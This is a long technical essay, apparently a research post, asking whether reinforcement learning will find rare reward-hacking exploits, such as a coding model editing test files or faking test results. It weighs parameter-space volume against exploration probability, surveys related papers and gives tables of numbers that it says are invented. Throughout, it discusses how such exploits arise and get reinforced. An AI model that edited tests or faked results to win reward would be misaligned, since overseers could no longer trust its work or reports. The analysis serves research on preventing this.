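This has the same form as the strong volume hypothesis, ρ(θ) · exp(−L(θ)), but it weights outputs instead of parameter settings. When there are two outcomes and the exploit earns Δ more reward, the optimum multiplies the exploit's starting odds by exp(Δ/β). An extra reward of about 2.3β therefore offsets a tenfold drop in the starting odds. The table gives the exploit's probability at the optimum for Δ = 1.

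| Starting probability | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.002% | 33% |

Halving the penalty turns a one-in-a-million exploit from occasional to near-constant behaviour. Mroueh notes that Lambert and colleagues had earlier found reward hacking when this penalty was weak, in tasks where a program checked whether the output met certain constraints. This result fits the formula, although a weak penalty also lets the policy change faster.

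Training may not reach the optimal policy. In the bottom right cell, the best policy exploits a third of the time, but training with 1,024 rollouts a step would take about a million steps to sample its first exploit. Mroueh's analysis of penalised GRPO instead assumes that each round of training finds the exact optimum, given the success probability after the previous round. With β = 1, a smoothing constant of 10⁻⁵ and a success probability of one in a million, his formula predicts almost certain success after one round, because dividing by the tiny standard deviation multiplies the reward by about 300. But a real group of 16 rollouts would almost certainly contain no successes, so the policy would not change.

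### Coverage

Theorists call the amount of probability the base model gives to good outputs its coverage. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure coverage by the largest ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) over all outputs, where π* is the penalised optimum and π₀ is the base model. They prove that, on the hardest problems, an algorithm that can learn about the policy only by drawing samples must draw roughly as many as the smaller of this ratio and exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. For the one-in-a-billion exploit with β = 0.05, the ratio is about 330 million and exp(R/β) is about 485 million.

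This bound applies to the number of outputs the model generates. The reward function may have to score far fewer, because algorithms that deliberately seek informative outputs can learn from few rewards even when coverage is poor. Foster and colleagues show that such algorithms are still subject to the bound on generated outputs. So, at least for the policies they study, in which only the last layer of weights changes, a company could not make a very rare exploit easy to find just by choosing more cleverly which outputs to score.

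Coverage comes from pretraining. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure it by how often the distribution that produced the training text yields a response to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability that the distribution gives it. They prove that keeping this share small is necessary and sufficient for success when one draws about N responses and keeps the best. Training on next-word prediction improves coverage faster than it improves the usual training loss, and the loss can even improve while coverage gets worse. Two base models with the same loss could therefore have very different exploration probabilities for the same exploit. For GRPO, Chen and colleagues write that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary, but that this is less well understood.

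### Does reinforcement learning go beyond its base model?

If training only amplifies what the base model already samples, it should only be able to teach exploits that the base model would produce given enough tries. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds for correct answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

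The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at k = 128. With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so the experimenters read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of those 25 problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained models can do, and that training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Coverage collapse is one possible cause of the narrowing, but their experiments do not isolate it.

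Later results partly support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small mathematics model failed when it always chose the most likely next word, but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but it already succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems had good coverage and provide little evidence about rare behaviour. The paper also reports modest but real improvements in reasoning from longer training.

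The main evidence on the other side comes from prolonged training. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Liu and colleagues found that their method, ProRL, extended what a model could solve on tasks where its base model did poorly, particularly puzzles with two-dimensional shapes made of letters. *RL Grokking Recipe* used artificial families of problems that required strategies the model had not learned, and training in stages brought the model to a full pass rate on one of them. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training with reference resets produced gains of 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% on mathematics over the starting model. Gains like these do not settle the dispute, because raising the probability of answers that the base model already gives occasionally would also produce them.

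Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "beyond the base model". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random words would eventually contain the right answer, and their claim is about realistic numbers of attempts. If the base model solves a problem with probability 10⁻⁴, it will fail all of 1,024 attempts about 90% of the time, and the problem will look out of reach. But a training run with 100,000 rollouts on such problems would produce ten successes to reinforce, on average. An exploit can therefore be absent from every test of the base model and still be common enough for a long training run to find.

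*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model with one correct response per prompt. It proves that if the base model gives that response probability α, a variant of the policy gradient can learn it with a number of reward checks proportional to 1/α. When the base model does little better than choosing words at random, α is exponentially small in the length of the response, so the number of checks can be exponentially large. In the paper's experiments, prompts that started with almost no chance of a correct response stayed there when the model received a reward only at the end, but the chance improved when the reward also checked each partial response. An exploit that earns reward only once it is complete falls under the first, harder condition.

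### Entropy bonuses

One way to find rarer outputs is to reward the policy for being unpredictable. An entropy bonus does this by adding −λ log π(a | s) to the reward for taking action a in situation s, so less likely actions get a larger bonus. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) distinguishes two effects of such bonuses and illustrates them with small control problems.

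An exploration bonus can smooth the objective by removing local optima. In one example, a car starts on the higher of two valley floors, and its reward increases with depth. Without a bonus, training can settle on a policy that keeps the car on the higher floor. A moderate bonus for visiting varied positions left a single optimum, close to the best driving policy. Much larger bonuses moved the optimum away from good driving, because the policy then got more reward from varying the car's position than from reaching greater depth.

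The bonus also changes the gradient estimates. Bolland and colleagues show this with a corridor of 15 tiles that gives a reward only at the far end. The policy has one parameter, the probability of stepping right, and the expected reward has no local optima for the bonus to remove. But when that probability is low, eight sampled walks of 100 moves almost never reach the end, and when none does, the estimated gradient is zero. The bonus supplies a non-zero gradient that pushes the policy towards more varied moves, until some walks reach the reward and the policy gradient can reinforce them.

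For a rare exploit the push is weaker. Adding the entropy bonus to the two-outcome model gives

dz/dt = ηp(1 − p)[Δ + λ ln((1 − p)/p)].

With p = 10⁻⁶, Δ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the bonus speeds up reinforcement of the exploit by only about 14%, because the whole expression is still multiplied by p. An engineer can compute the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities exactly, so this term can take effect before the model samples the exploit. But it favours every unlikely word, and nearly all sequences of unlikely words are gibberish. Small increases could still compound into a large effect on an extreme exploit. For example, a bonus that doubled the chance of each of ten unusual steps would make the full sequence 1,024 times as likely.

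## Can one quantity be large while the other is small?

Yes, although one inequality ties them together. Suppose an experimenter draws a parameter setting θ from μ and takes one rollout from its policy. The chance that this rollout contains the exploit is E[p], the exploration probability averaged over parameter space. Let v_t be the share of settings with p(θ) ≥ t. Each of those settings contributes at least t to the average and the others contribute at least zero, so

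t · v_t ≤ E[p].

With the threshold of one half, the volume share v is at most 2E[p]. For example, if 4% of settings doctor the tests at least half the time, at least 2% of rollouts from randomly drawn settings contain a doctored test file. A large volume share therefore implies a large average exploration probability, but the reverse does not hold. If every setting doctors the tests in 1% of its attempts, E[p] is 1% and v is zero.

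### Many rollouts from one checkpoint

We can infer little about training from the inequality, because each training step samples its whole batch of rollouts from one checkpoint. Suppose one setting in a thousand always doctors the tests and the other 999 never do, so that v and E[p] are both 0.1%. A thousand rollouts, each from a freshly drawn setting, would include a doctored test file about 63% of the time. A thousand rollouts from a single randomly drawn setting would include one only 0.1% of the time, and then all thousand would have one. The expected number of exploits is one either way, but with a single setting, training almost never has an exploit to reinforce.

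Repeated sampling from one model can also produce behaviour that has no volume share. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. Ten million rollouts from a checkpoint with p = 10⁻⁶ have a 99.995% chance of containing at least one exploit, even if no nearby parameter setting exploits more often.

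A checkpoint is also not a typical draw from μ. Even when μ is a narrow bell curve centred on the checkpoint, p at the checkpoint can be thousands of times smaller than the average of p over the surrounding parameters.

### Gaussian noise around a checkpoint

If a checkpoint doctors the tests with probability 10⁻⁶, the exploit's log-odds z are about −13.8. We then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. If the log-odds respond linearly to the noise, only the part of the noise along the gradient g = ∇z changes z. The shift in z is then normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s = σ‖g‖. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) splits random perturbations in the same way to analyse how they change the reward.

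A perturbed model counts as exploiting if its log-odds are at least zero. The nearby share of exploiting policies is therefore

v = Φ(−13.8/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table gives this share for four values of s, along with the average exploration probability over the neighbourhood.

| s | Nearby share of exploiting policies | Average exploration probability |
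|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻⁴³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | about 3 × 10⁻¹² | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 8% | 9% |

The checkpoint has the same exploration probability in every row. With s = 5, the exploit appears in one in a million rollouts from the checkpoint, but it would appear in about one in 200 if each rollout came from a freshly perturbed copy. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood with very few good settings a needle in a haystack and one with many a thicket. An exploit with p = 10⁻⁶ could be in either kind of neighbourhood. The values of s in the table are invented for illustration.

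The gradient g also affects how fast training reinforces the exploit. With many parameters instead of the single one in the two-outcome model, the policy gradient moves the log-odds at the rate

dz/dt = ηΔp(1 − p)‖g‖².

At a fixed noise level σ, raising s from 2 to 5 makes reinforcement about six times as fast but the nearby share about a billion times as large. Two exploits with the same starting probability could therefore differ moderately in how fast they take over and enormously in volume. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found in experiments with coding models that a higher starting rate of hacking did not necessarily lead to an earlier takeover. Differences in ‖g‖ are one possible reason, but the paper did not measure them.

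### How far the linear response can be trusted

Everything in the table assumes a linear response, which Dailey and colleagues' results partially check. They took checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at several points in its training on Sudoku and Countdown puzzles, and perturbed each one 300 times at each of several noise levels. Around the base model, the mean reward stayed roughly constant and its spread grew about linearly with the size of the noise, as a linear response implies. After 100 training steps, larger noise consistently lowered the reward. After 500 steps, the perturbed Sudoku models scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed one at a noise level of 0.001 per weight.

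The assumption is therefore easier to defend for a starting model than for a trained one. Even for a starting model, the evidence is indirect, because an average score on 800 puzzles may respond to noise differently from the log-odds of one rare behaviour. If noise mostly damages a model's competence, it should also damage the competence that the exploit requires. If noise with s = 5 also lowered the exploit's log-odds by 5 on average, the nearby share would fall from 0.3% to just under 0.01%.

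Theory gives little reason to expect a linear response at practical noise levels. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that nonlinear terms can remain in the average effect of Gaussian noise once the noise per weight is of order 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. For 7 billion parameters, 1/√d is about 0.000012, far less than the 0.001 used in the Sudoku runs. The theorem describes a limit as d grows, so it does not prove that any particular model responds nonlinearly.

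The formula is least accurate for exploits with many steps, which are of most interest here. Suppose doctoring the tests takes ten steps and the model takes each with probability 0.25, so the whole sequence has a probability of about 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that the noise shifts the log-odds of each step independently, with a standard deviation of 2.1, which corresponds to s = 5 in the linear formula. The whole sequence can reach a probability of one half only if every step has a probability of at least one half. Any given step does so in about 30% of perturbed models, and all ten do in only about 6 in a million. The formula's estimate of 0.3% is therefore more than 400 times too high. If the noise instead moved all ten steps up or down together, still with s = 5, the true share of models would be about one in 100 million.

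### Four cases

Starting probability and sensitivity to noise can vary separately, so all four combinations of large and small are possible. The next table gives an example of each from the coding model, again with invented numbers and the linear formula. The last two columns show how common the exploit would be under each explanation at the end of a 10,000-rollout run, if it earns more reward than honest work.

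| Exploit | Exploration probability | Nearby share | Volume explanation | Exploration explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a writable test file when the tests contradict each other | 20% | 24% (s = 2) | Common | Common |
| Copying the expected outputs from one of 100 similar files, which the model opens at random | 1% | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ (s = 0.5) | Rare | Common |
| Editing the tests after training against it, when many small changes to the weights would undo that training | 10⁻⁶ | 8% (s = 10) | Common | Rare |
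| Faking the result on a separate test machine | 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻⁴³ (s = 2) | Rare | Rare |

The contradictory tests and the separate test machine don't help us choose between the volume and exploration explanations, because both predict the same outcome in each case. These may also be the most typical cases. A simple exploit that the model already uses occasionally may well be common among models with similar parameters too, and an elaborate one is likely to be rare on both measures. The copied outputs and the suppressed test editing are more informative.

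#### Often sampled, but almost never the usual behaviour nearby

A model can realistically sample an exploit about 1% of the time. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that can run code and edit files, compares the language model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a related model trained by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with model evaluation, gives their exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. Both rates are below the threshold of one half, so a volume share would count neither model as exploiting, even though R1-Zero exploits over 20 times as often.

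In the most extreme version of this case, the model copies the outputs exactly 1% of the time at every nearby checkpoint. The log-odds are then the same throughout the neighbourhood, so g is zero. Policy-gradient training would sample the exploit regularly but could not make it more likely, because no small change to the parameters does so. This limits the exploration explanation, since training can reinforce a sampled exploit only if small parameter changes affect its probability.

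The version in the table is less extreme. With s = 0.5, about 95% of perturbed models copy the outputs between 0.4% and 2.7% of the time, and practically none do so half the time. But because g is not zero, a move of length 9.2σ along it raises the log-odds by 4.6, which is enough to make the model copy half the time. A typical random perturbation of a 7-billion-parameter model has length σ√d, or about 84,000σ, nearly all of it in directions that do not affect the exploit. The nearest exploiting settings are therefore about 9,000 times closer to the checkpoint than a typical perturbed model. Random perturbations miss them because they almost never move far enough along g.

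A policy gradient can find that direction from the sampled exploits, and a run of 10,000 rollouts would provide about a hundred of them before any reinforcement. If training still failed to make the exploit common, despite a clear reward advantage and a non-zero g, that would be strong evidence against the exploration explanation. If the exploit became dominant, that would show that a tiny nearby share doesn't prevent training from reinforcing it.

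#### Rarely sampled, but common nearby

Suppose the company has trained the model to leave test files alone, but the training is fragile, and 8% of perturbed copies go back to editing them. If the exploration explanation is right, the model should nearly always still be honest after 10,000 rollouts, because it would probably never sample the exploit. If the strong volume hypothesis is right, training should often end with the model editing test files. Honest settings fill about 11 times as much of the neighbourhood as the exploit, so the exploit needs a reward advantage large enough to multiply its weight by 11. If the exploit's nearby share were 3 × 10⁻¹², that factor would have to be several hundred billion.

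A method that tries nearby parameter settings would find this exploit easily. *Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Exploration of Sparse Parameter Space* (2025) describes such a method, which generates candidate policies around recent checkpoints, runs them, and restarts training from the best. If 8% of candidates edited the tests, a set of 50 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one that did. The company would have learned nothing about this risk from the original checkpoint's exploration probability.

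If ordinary training ended in test editing, that would not by itself prove the volume explanation. Updates on honest rollouts also move the parameters, and in such a fragile neighbourhood they might raise p long before the model samples its first exploit. The policy gradient could then reinforce the exploit as usual. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenter would have to track p throughout the run.

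### What a decisive experiment would need

A defender of the volume explanation could object that the nearby share is the wrong volume, because the catchment-area version compares only whole catchment areas. In a toy model with a quadratic loss, Scherlis and Belrose show that gradient descent concentrates probability exponentially faster along steeply curved directions than along flat ones, so it does not sample settings in proportion to volume, even after allowing for the loss. If the honest and exploiting settings near a checkpoint share a catchment area, the catchment-area version does not predict which of them training will reach. The defender would have to accept the strong hypothesis locally or show that the exploit has its own catchment area.

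Measuring p is difficult when it is very small. Deng and colleagues estimated starting rates from 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 coding problems, about a million in all. An exploit with p = 10⁻⁶ would turn up about once in the whole set. But an experimenter who already knows the exploit can write out an attempt that contains it and calculate π(τ | θ) exactly. This gives a lower bound on p, since the model could carry out the exploit in other ways. Repeating the calculation on a few hundred perturbed copies shows how much the log-probability varies, which gives a rough value for s even if no copy samples the exploit. A commenter on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* suggested also measuring the reward around solutions that already exploit.

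With such estimates, the experimenter could look for pairs of exploits with the same reward and starting probability but different s. Suppose both start at 1%, one with s = 0.5 and the other with s = 2. Their nearby shares are 2 × 10⁻²⁰ and about 1%, so the volume explanation predicts that training will nearly always favour the second. In the two-outcome model, the second should take over about 16 times as fast, but the first should also take over if the run is long enough.

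## Does parameter-space volume predict the policy that reinforcement learning produces?

The evidence that volume predicts what training finds comes mostly from supervised learning, where researchers still disagree about how much volume explains. For reinforcement learning, there is a theory and a small gridworld experiment that agrees with it. The theory has difficulty with extreme exploits, which the policy almost never samples.

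### Random sampling against gradient descent

One way to test the volume hypothesis is to compare two sets of networks that fit the same training data, one trained by gradient descent and the other found by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit. If both sets behave alike on new data, the relative volumes of the possible solutions explain that behavior, and gradient descent contributes little beyond finding a fit.

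Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison one function at a time. They counted two classifiers as the same function if they labelled every item in a test set the same way. For each combination of architecture and data, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), stopping each one as soon as it made no training errors. They recorded how often each function appeared, then estimated how often random sampling would give the same function. The two probabilities agreed closely across several architectures, on data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. The random-sampling probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the few functions with the highest probabilities, which were simple and made few test errors.

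Mingard and colleagues used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide layers, because drawing random networks until enough of them fitted the data would have taken far too long. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation does not apply to practical networks, whose layers are finitely wide. Mingard and colleagues had anticipated this objection by using fairly wide layers, and they cite earlier work in which the approximation was accurate at finite width.

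In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used the Guess & Check method, which draws random networks until one fits the training data. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The method is feasible only with very little training data, because a coin-flipping classifier has a one in 65,536 chance of labelling 16 examples correctly and about a one in 4 billion chance of labelling 32 correctly. They found that, with so little training data, the random networks were about as accurate on test data as networks trained by SGD.

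Peleg and Hein traced much of this agreement to a poor starting point for SGD. They produced 2,000 small image classifiers with SGD and 2,000 by random sampling, all of which correctly labelled 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for random sampling. Weights this large make the network's outputs so extreme that the loss nearly vanishes once every training label is right, so SGD stops improving early. With the usual smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Random sampling did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these networks leaves their classifications unchanged. In this experiment, the networks that SGD tends to find fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

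SGD improved as the networks got wider, while random sampling stayed about the same, so Peleg and Hein credit the improvement to SGD. Adding layers made both methods worse, which they attribute to the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) supports the width result in theory. It proves that Guess & Check generalises worse as width increases in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. But it also proves that Guess & Check improves with depth in that model, contrary to what Peleg and Hein observed in image classifiers.

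Random networks can still generalise without an optimiser. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a network of width W and depth D whose parameters are drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can represent the true rule, the random network is wrong on at most about wdWD/n of new inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof embeds the small network in the large one in many ways, and slightly varies the weights of each copy so that the copies fill a positive volume. Together, the copies fill more volume than the networks that fit the data but generalise badly. This result does not conflict with Peleg and Hein's, because it bounds the error of random networks and does not compare them with SGD. The bound also rises with width.

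The embedding argument also applies to undesirable behavior. If a small network could carry out a simple exploit, a large one would contain many copies of it. An extreme exploit that needs a large, intricate network would leave fewer weights spare and probably occupy less volume.

### Counting functions and measuring volume

Whether there are "more" networks of one kind than another depends on what one counts. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope criticize a counting argument that gives equal weight to every function, meaning every possible table of inputs and outputs. The volume hypothesis instead weights each function by the share of parameter space that implements it.

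Some of the essay's critics develop this contrast in the comments, though the essay does not. One replies that simpler functions have more parameter settings. Another explains that this is because a simpler specification leaves more bits that can take any value. If every program is 100 bits long, a function that needs only 20 of those bits has 2⁸⁰ programs, while one that needs 60 has 2⁴⁰. The first has about a trillion times as many programs, although a function count includes each function only once. Belrose and Pope's addition example therefore refutes the function count but not the volume hypothesis.

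Two commenters also disagree about what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. One argues that it adds nothing, because the weights alone determine the result. The other answers that multiplying numbers by weights is simply how one calculates a probability. Both agree that some weighting is necessary, so the dispute is largely about terminology. The need for weighting means that listing a thousand ways for the coding model to fake a test result does not show that faking is likely, since all thousand together could occupy less volume than one ordinary repair strategy.

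Belrose and Pope also point out that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, if engineers scale the starting weights and learning rate correctly. They use this as an argument against counting functions. Together with Peleg and Hein's finding that width does not help random sampling, it is also evidence against volume as a complete explanation.

### A posterior over policies

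Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the volume idea to reinforcement learning. They replace the training loss with regret, G(θ), the difference between the best achievable average reward and the average reward of the policy at θ. If the best policy always passes the tests and the coding model passes 90% of the time, its regret is 0.1. After n rollouts, the theory gives each parameter setting a weight of

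ρ(θ) · exp(−n·Gₙ(θ)),

where ρ is a density chosen before training and Gₙ is an estimate of regret from the rollouts. Dividing by the total weight gives a probability distribution, which Elliott and colleagues call the generalised posterior. It has the same form as the strong volume hypothesis, with n times the estimated regret as the loss.

Estimating the regret of every θ is harder than estimating a training loss, because other policies produced the data. Let θᵢ be the checkpoint that produced rollout τᵢ, and let g(τᵢ) be the amount by which the rollout's reward fell short of the best average reward from the same starting situation. The estimate is

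Gₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ [π(τᵢ | θ) / π(τᵢ | θᵢ)] · g(τᵢ).

The ratio corrects for the change of policy by weighting each rollout. A rollout that the candidate θ would produce twice as often as the checkpoint did gets a weight of two, and one that θ would never produce gets a weight of zero. The environment's probabilities cancel, so calculating the ratio doesn't require knowing how the environment works.

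To see where the posterior concentrates, Elliott and colleagues define the free energy F of a region as minus the logarithm of its total weight. A region with lower free energy is more probable. For a small region around a local minimum of regret, they prove that

F ≈ nG + λ log n,

where G is the estimated regret at the minimum, λ is its local learning coefficient, the measure of how fast a basin's volume shrinks with the tolerance, and log is the natural logarithm. The second term comes from volume. With n rollouts, the posterior tolerates extra regret of only about 1/n, and the volume within that tolerance shrinks roughly as n to the power −λ.

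Suppose an honest policy has higher regret than an exploit but a lower λ. The first term grows faster with n, so the posterior favours the honest policy at first and the exploit later. The switch comes at n*, the solution of

n* / log n* = δλ / δG,

where δλ is how much higher the exploit's λ is and δG is how much lower its regret is. If δλ = 10 and δG = 0.1, the right-hand side is 100 and n* is about 650 rollouts. Reducing δG to 0.01 moves the switch to about 9,100 rollouts, as does raising δλ to 100. If the exploit is simpler than honest work and also earns more, there is no switch, and the exploit is ahead throughout. If the two earn the same reward, the simpler one stays ahead however large n becomes.

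Small volume is only a weak obstacle in this theory. Suppose the exploit's region is smaller by a further constant factor of 10²⁰, which the leading terms leave out. In the first example, this delays the switch only from about 650 rollouts to about 1,170, because the reward advantage accumulates with every rollout while the volume enters through its logarithm. Elliott and colleagues also note that the choice of ρ can delay or remove a switch.

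The theorem has conditions that a coding task could easily break. One is that no rollout gets more reward than the best policy averages from the same starting situation. If the test machine crashes at random in 2% of attempts, the best policy averages 0.98 but a rollout without a crash can get 1, which breaks the condition. For a local minimum that is not the overall best, the variance of the reweighted estimate must also stay within a limit. So the formula can compare an honest policy with an exploit that gets more reward only if someone has checked that limit for the honest policy.

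### The gridworld test

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on a 13×13 grid. Walls filled the border, leaving 11×11 open cells. The mouse could move in four directions and earned a reward for reaching the cheese, with a smaller reward the longer it took. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. A network with 15 convolutional layers controlled the mouse and was trained with plain REINFORCE. Because the grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, they could calculate the regret exactly.

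Training went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on a shortest path, and finally went directly to the cheese. Regret stayed roughly constant within each phase and fell quickly between phases, while the estimated λ rose. Across 25 runs with different random seeds, the mean estimate was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these runs to maximize the number with both transitions. At some other settings, training skipped the middle phase.

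These results match the prediction that training goes from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. But they don't show that volume caused the transitions. A policy gradient can produce long plateaus and sudden changes by itself, as it did in the two-outcome model, where an exploit stayed below 1% of rollouts for almost the whole run. More complex policies may also take longer to learn regardless of what slows training.

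The middle phase could easily be an exploration problem. When both positions are random, the cheese is directly above, directly left, or up and to the left of the mouse in only 29% of cases. In the other 71%, the mouse has to move right or down at least once, which the middle policy hardly ever does. As the policy becomes more consistent, it samples fewer of the moves that would earn the missing reward. The wait before the final phase may therefore depend on how often the mouse still makes these moves, rather than on the difference in λ.

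Elliott and colleagues also varied how strongly the reward favoured short paths. When this preference was weaker, the middle policy took longer to appear, if it appeared at all. The free energy formula predicts this because a smaller δG makes n* larger. The two-outcome model predicts it too, because REINFORCE's takeover time in that model is inversely proportional to the reward gap. A better test would force the mouse to make occasional random moves while collecting data, and correct for them with the ratios in Gₙ. In the formula, n* does not depend to leading order on which policies supplied the data, so the final phase should start after about the same number of rollouts. If exploration is the bottleneck, it should start much earlier.

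Evidence of a preference for volume is clearer within the final phase. In every run, the estimated λ gradually declined while the policy barely changed, which Elliott and colleagues interpret as training settling into simpler representations of the same behaviour. However, a preference among parameter settings for one policy does little to predict which policy training will reach.

Volume may also help to decide between policies that earn the same reward. If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward, and the network learns to go to the corner. A comment under Belrose and Pope's essay describes a similar policy, trained on a video game, that learned to go right instead of collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand edge. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this, so a small amount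 of sampled evidence was enough to overcome the preference for the simpler policy.

Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between the posterior and gradient training remains an open problem. Their theory describes where an idealised learner would put its probability after n rollouts, but gradient training has to reach that region in small steps from its starting parameters.

### What the data can say about an unsampled exploit

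The regret estimate requires every rollout the candidate policy could produce to have had a positive probability under the policy that collected the data. Language models formally meet this requirement when they sample from their full distribution, because they give every next word some probability. If engineers exclude the least likely words during sampling, some exploits have exactly zero probability, and more data cannot correct the estimate.

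A positive probability does not help much when it is tiny. Elliott and colleagues do not analyse this case, so what follows is an inference from their formula. For example, the starting policy produces the exploit on the separate test machine with probability 10⁻¹². The exploit always earns a reward of 1, while honest work averages 0.9. The company collects 10,000 rollouts, and all of them are honest.

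A candidate policy that always carries out the exploit would almost never produce any of the 10,000 sampled rollouts, so every ratio in Gₙ is close to zero, and so is its estimated regret. This estimate happens to be right, because the policy's true regret is zero. A candidate that always writes gibberish and earns nothing would not produce the sampled rollouts either, so its estimated regret is also close to zero, although its true regret is 1. The data cannot distinguish the two candidates, and both have lower estimated regret than the honest policy, whose estimate is about 0.1.

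The estimate is still correct on average over all possible datasets. If the starting policy produces a particular piece of gibberish with probability 10⁻¹², and the candidate always produces it, a dataset of 10,000 rollouts that contained it once would give an estimated regret of 100 million. Such datasets are so rare that the average estimate is 1. A company with one ordinary-sized dataset will see an estimate of zero.

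The posterior would therefore move away from honest work without any evidence that the exploit earns reward. It would spread over all the behaviours the company has never sampled, in proportion to their volume under ρ, and gibberish surely has far more volume than an elaborate exploit. Only samples of gibberish could rule it out. The free energy formula avoids this problem because it describes the limit of unlimited data, in which every possible behaviour has appeared many times. For this exploit, that would take far more than 10¹² rollouts, so the figure of 650 in the earlier example cannot predict when a real training run would adopt such an exploit, even if δλ and δG were the same.

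The idealised posterior treats unknown behaviour as if it were excellent. The policy gradient in the gridworld errs in the opposite direction, because when plain REINFORCE makes successful rollouts more likely, it tends to make moves that the policy did not sample rarer. In both cases, the exploit's own reward has an effect only once a rollout contains the exploit.

### Better policies that training did not reach

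If volume decided the outcome, training should rarely miss a higher-reward region large enough for random perturbations to hit. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) examined the reward around trained policies in 27 widely used environments in *Cliff Diving*. They took the best checkpoint of an agent trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They moved its parameters along two random directions and measured the average reward at each point of the resulting plane.

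In the easiest control tasks, regions of high reward often filled the whole plot. Plots for Atari games with rare rewards instead had large flat areas and small, irregular peaks. The plots for Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture contained nearby policies that scored higher than the one training had found. In Private Eye, a wide area of zero reward separated the agent from a distant peak with a much higher score. Sullivan and colleagues explain that the flat areas occur because the agent's rewards do not vary there.

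The peaks in two random directions suggest that those better policies were not extremely rare in the surrounding parameter space, yet PPO missed them. This fits the exploration explanation better than the volume explanation, but the evidence is limited. None of the peaks was an exploit, and except in Freeway, even the peaks in these games represented weak policies. In several games the reward also varied between episodes by more than its average, though the experimenters ran one or two million environment steps at each point to keep the averages reliable.

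Sullivan and colleagues also moved the parameters along the policy gradient and often found cliffs, where the reward held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. A2C, an older policy-gradient method, often stepped over these cliffs into regions of low reward, while PPO avoided them. Those regions have the same volume under either method, so volume alone can't explain the difference.

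## What changes when training searches over parameters instead of sampled outputs?

PPO can miss a better policy close to its current parameters because it learns only from outputs sampled from the current policy. Evolution strategies instead test nearby parameter settings. The share of those settings that produce exploits therefore directly affects the quantity that training maximises, so if parameter-space volume matters anywhere in reinforcement learning, it should matter here.

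### One update, step by step

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* applies the method to all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw N noise vectors ε₁, ..., ε_N, each with one standard normal number per parameter, and make N copies of the model with parameters θ + σεₙ. Most of the experiments used N = 30.
2. Run each copy on the training tasks and record its reward Rₙ.
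3. Subtract the mean of the N rewards from each one and divide by their standard deviation, which gives Zₙ.
4. Move the parameters to θ + (α/N) Σ Zₙεₙ, where α is the step size.

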